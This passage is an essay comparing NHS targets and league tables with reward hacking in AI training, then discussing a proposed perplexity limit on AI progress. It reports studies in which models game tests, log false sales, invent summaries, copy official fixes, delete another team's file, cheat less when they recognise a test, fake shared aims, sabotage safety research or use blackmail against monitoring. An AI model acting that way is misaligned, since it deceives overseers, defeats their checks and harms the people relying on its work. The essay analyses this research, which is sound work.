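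Crowding out, in which payments or penalties weaken a person's own motives, such as duty, supports Curtis's argument better. If that happened in the NHS, managers learned to be selfish from the targets. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published the best-known field experiment on this in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2000. They followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for collecting a child at least ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed at the higher rate when the centres dropped the fine after week 16. Little changed at the four centres that never charged a fine.

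The parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. They may also have learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen to them, which would explain the increase in lateness without any change in their motives. Gneezy and Rustichini discuss both possibilities. Either way, the experiment doesn't transfer easily to the NHS, because the fine made lateness more common, whereas English ambulances got faster under the threat of a bad rating. Crowding out could still have damaged the work that nobody measured. Showing this would have required measuring the motives of NHS staff before and after the targets were introduced, and again after the penalties ended, because damage from crowding out should persist.

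A manager can also game a target without being selfish, if the measure leaves out part of the goal. Suppose an appointment does 3 units of good for a returning eye patient and 2 for a new one. A manager who cares only about patients will give the slot to the returning patient. Now suppose only new appointments count towards the hospital's rating, and the manager expects each one to do another 2 units of good for future patients, because badly rated hospitals had trouble recruiting staff. A new appointment is then worth 4 units, so the same manager will give the slot to the new patient, and the returning patient will have to wait.

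If this explanation is right, harm will be concentrated in unmeasured work, whoever is in charge, and a target will do real good where the measure is close to the goal. Managers will also return to neglected work if the measure expands to include it. The first two predictions match much of the evidence. Follow-up eye appointments had no target, and patients lost their sight. Time matters a great deal in treating sepsis, and a time target seems to have saved sepsis patients. The "hello nurse" also fits, because a greeting within five minutes was easier to count than a proper assessment.

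Incomplete measurement doesn't explain why ambulance staff would write down a false time. They also needed a motive, which could have been fear for their jobs or loyalty to a service they thought the ratings treated unfairly. Still, incomplete measurement explains more of the documented cases than selfishness or crowding out does, and the explanation doesn't depend on any particular theory of human nature. This is a problem for Curtis, who blames the failures on the government's view of people.

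Julian Le Grand, an economist who advised Blair from 2003 to 2005, thought that governments should stop basing policy on a single view of what motivates people. In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (2003), he called public-spirited people knights and selfish ones knaves. Knaves can exploit a policy designed for knights, but a policy designed for knaves may turn knights into knaves. Le Grand warned that targets could do this by rewarding whoever produced the right numbers. He wanted policies that would work for both groups, such as a Conservative scheme that gave family doctors a budget for their patients' hospital care and let them spend any savings on improving their practices. This would appeal to knights because it improved the service and to knaves because it gave them nicer premises.

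Le Grand's argument is a good reply to the view that public services must choose between trust and suspicion. It also shows that at least one of Blair's advisers took crowding out seriously. But the measurement problem remains, because a doctor of either kind can save money by avoiding patients who are expensive to treat.

### Targets and league tables in 2026

Hospitals have not met the four-hour standard nationally for years. Ministers set it at 98% of patients in 2004 and relaxed it to 95% in 2010. According to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*, the 95% standard remains in place, but the planning framework for 2026/27 to 2028/29 sets an objective of 82%. In July 2026 none of the 120 trusts with a major emergency department reached 95%, according to NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2026* (2026), and 47,438 patients waited more than 12 hours for a bed after a doctor had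 decided to admit them. The evidence that the target saved lives comes from years when most hospitals were meeting it, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a target that everyone misses.

Star ratings ended in 2005, but the government brought back league tables of NHS trusts in September 2025. Healthcare Management's *Leagues tables mark 'new era of transparency and accountability', claims DHSC* quotes Hugh Alderwick of the Health Foundation, a health charity, calling past experience with them "distinctly mixed". The latest tables, published on 10 September 2026 and listed in NHS England's *NHS oversight framework*, rank trusts by an average score across many measures. NHS England advised readers to treat the first year's results with caution. HSJ's *Biggest climbers and fallers in trust league table* reports that six acute hospital trusts rose or fell by 30 places or more in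 the last quarter of that year. Hospitals rarely improve or decline that much in three months, so a good part of the movement is probably noise.

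## How far the argument applies to AI systems trained on proxies

A hospital manager can resent a target, argue against it or leave the job, but an AI system in training lacks this independence from its score, because the training procedure changes the system itself in whatever direction raises the score.

Developers train large language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the right continuation more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Both stages use a proxy for what the developers want. For example, they may want working software, but no program can measure that directly, so they count how many automated tests the code passes, just as the four-hour wait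 was used as a proxy for good emergency care.

Training doesn't produce a perfect maximiser of the proxy either. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons: a model has limited capacity, it learns from finite data, and training stops before finding the best possible solution.

*The Trap* is older than these systems, and Curtis's later criticism of AI is about what machines do to their users, which has little to do with how developers train them. In his film *HyperNormalisation* (2016), he tells the story of ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s that turned whatever people typed into a question, as some psychotherapists do. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Curtis concludes that people felt secure when they saw themselves reflected, and that later software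 did the same on a huge scale by offering them more of what they already liked. The link between *The Trap* and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, is an inference from the evidence on targets.

### Selection and gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguished four ways in which a proxy can come apart from its goal, building on an earlier essay by Garrabrant:

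- In regressional failure, choosing the highest score also means choosing the luckiest errors in the score.
- In extremal failure, the highest scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
- In causal failure, the person in charge acts in a way that breaks the link, like a teacher who changes the marks without teaching anyone anything.
- In adversarial failure, someone with different aims exploits the measure, as in the story (possibly untrue) that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

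The regressional kind is the mildest. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate models and keeps the one with the highest score. The models' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest of 100 draws from that distribution averages about 2.5. Scores are √2 times as spread out as true values, so the winning score averages about 3.5. Error accounts for half of the variance in scores, so it also accounts for half of the winning score on average, and the winning model's true value averages about 1.8.

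The developer gets much less value than the score suggested, but far more than the 0 expected from picking at random. Selecting from more candidates still increases the expected value. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates would score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7.

Gaming a proxy can raise a system's score while making the result worse. Suppose a system has ten hours to spend on a task. An hour of real work adds 1 to both its score and the value of the result, while an hour of gaming adds 3 to the score and subtracts 0.5 from the value.

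| Hours of real work | Hours of gaming | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | −5 |

A system that maximises its score will spend all ten hours gaming, and anyone who sees only the scores will think it the best of the three. If an auditor catches a share *p* of the gaming and cancels the points, but imposes no further penalty, an hour of gaming earns 3(1 − *p*) points on average. This is less than the 1 point for honest work only when *p* is more than two-thirds. If the auditor catches half the gaming, an hour of it still earns 1.5 points on average.

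Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy will plausibly, by default, reach a point where further optimisation does harm. Since nobody can locate that point beforehand, they want to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The two examples suggest that a gap between the proxy and the goal is not enough to support this conclusion. In the first, value keeps rising however hard the developer selects, while in the second it falls with every hour of gaming. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether real systems find ways to game their scores, and how often they use them.

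### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking is when an AI system games the score it is trained or tested on. The evaluation organisation METR reported in June 2025 that o3, an OpenAI model, did this in 30.4% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. Luo, Luu and colleagues cite these figures in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) and note METR's suggestion that the model may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see how the scoring worked there. Because the rate for one model can differ fortyfold between test sets, no single percentage can describe how much a model cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against pooling such rates for this reason.

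Comparing models before and after training is more informative about what training does. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. One resembles the examples in Curtis's second film. A model working in sales on the last day of the quarter can't reach its quota with the valid sales in its inbox, but it could log an invalid one, such as a colleague's. In another, the model must summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and has information that the checking program only checks for an answer in the right format. Some models invented a summary of the missing article.

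The researchers compared four pairs of models, each before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. The trained model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The rate rose by an average of 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training had used coding problems, so the models may have learned particular coding tricks, but the rise elsewhere suggests they also learned something more general. *EvalSafetyGap* reports a similar contrast from another test, in which DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and a version with reinforcement learning cheated 13.9% of the time.

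Results for the newest models are less uniform. Luo and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used language models to look for cheating in the records of 3,810 passing attempts on five sets of tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to fix bugs in real software, the most common cheat was to copy the official fix from the project's stored history. Among the solved tasks they compared, the share with a confirmed cheat rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its later Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

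Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the companies had largely fixed the problem, because they did not ensure that every model had the same access to the project history and the internet. A model that stops cheating on a task may then fail it, which removes the task from the comparison, but this accounts for only about 7 points of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

Rates of reward hacking still differ widely between companies. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs each model through 25 reward-hacking scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was using.

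Rates may also be low because the models recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line to the instructions, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task, but it gives some reason to doubt that a near-zero rate in a recognisable test will hold in ordinary use.

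### What carries over

The gap between measure and goal is almost the same in AI systems as in hospitals. A trust that alters its waiting list and a model that logs a colleague's sale both improve the record without improving what it is meant to measure. The models had no salary, bonus or career to protect, so gaming does not require human self-interest. It requires only that gap and some pressure to score well, which the models get from training. This supports the view that NHS gaming arose from incomplete measurement rather than from the officials' view of human nature.

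Repairs also have the familiar problem that closing one loophole can leave another open. Luo and colleagues describe a task in which someone had blocked the route to a protected file in the project history, but a second copy remained elsewhere, and the model read it in one of seven new attempts. Developers do have an advantage over health ministers, because they can read a record of everything the model did, repair the task and run it again the same day. But a government can give up a target altogether, as England did with its star ratings, whereas reinforcement learning needs some kind of score.

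Curtis's main complaint, that people are not calculating maximisers, does not apply directly to AI systems, because developers deliberately train them towards a score. But the resulting systems aren't quite calculating maximisers either. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to log invalid sales, the rate of gaming in that setting fell almost to zero, even though false sales still counted towards the quota and a pure score-maximiser would have ignored the instruction.

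Curtis's claim that people come to fit the model applied to them has a closer parallel in AI training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained an AI model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and gave it information about the cheats. As it learned to cheat, it also began to do things the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

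In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. They then put the model in unrelated situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring it and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking trading rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes. Other models were told during training that their only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as "aligned behavior in this case". They also cheated, but in the unrelated situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

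The same reward for the same act had different effects on how a model behaved elsewhere, depending on how the instructions described the act. The experiment also measured how agents behave in other situations before and after they learn to game a score, which nobody measured in the NHS. This is the best support that AI research offers for Curtis's idea that a system of rewards can change those who live under it.

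The framing has the opposite effect from the one Curtis would expect, though. He thinks that treating people as score-chasers helps to make them care about little but the score, whereas telling the model that it only had to chase the score limited the damage. A plausible reason is that the model had already learned to associate cheating with bad character, and permission to cheat weakens that association. Perhaps fiddling a waiting list likewise changes a manager who thinks it wrong more than one who thinks it is part of the job, but an experiment on a language model is poor evidence about managers.

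Jose and Stastny then tried something closer to teaching a doctrine. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the cheating models that had not seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view of a practice can evidently be a poor guide to how learning that practice will affect its behaviour.

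It is unclear how reliable the permission effect is. Jose and Stastny note that another group, Golechha and colleagues, repeated the Anthropic experiment and found no measurable benefit from permission. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that permission could hide misbehaviour without removing it. Their models answered ordinary questions well but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the note used in training, sometimes even when the prompt had the opposite meaning. They trained their models on examples of bad behaviour, not by reinforcement learning, and the problem was smaller but still present in the versions closest to Anthropic's method.

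### A proposed limit on AI

AI companies may soon have numerical limits of their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Pretraining loss, the figure developers usually quote, is the logarithm of perplexity. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

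Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. In one of his examples, reported in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. In another, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, and scored 137.

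Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company can change its figure by altering how it trains a model or the format in which it tests it. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. As at the eye clinic, effort would move to whatever the measure leaves out, even if nobody cheated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises similar objections about reinforcement learning and about comparing figures between companies, but still considers perplexity highly useful as one measure among several.

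Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall. If that held everywhere, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. But the data come from a period with no cap, when companies had less reason to look for gains that don't lower perplexity. Goodhart's law suggests the relationship between perplexity and capability would weaken once a limit depends on it, and Ivanov is also unsure that the figure would hold under a cap.

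Kaplan's objections seem right against a limit based on loss alone, but that is not quite what Pachocki proposed. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would leave fewer gaps, but the NHS star ratings also combined many measures, and trusts could still game them, partly because they supplied much of the data. At present, each AI company also calculates its loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the figures.
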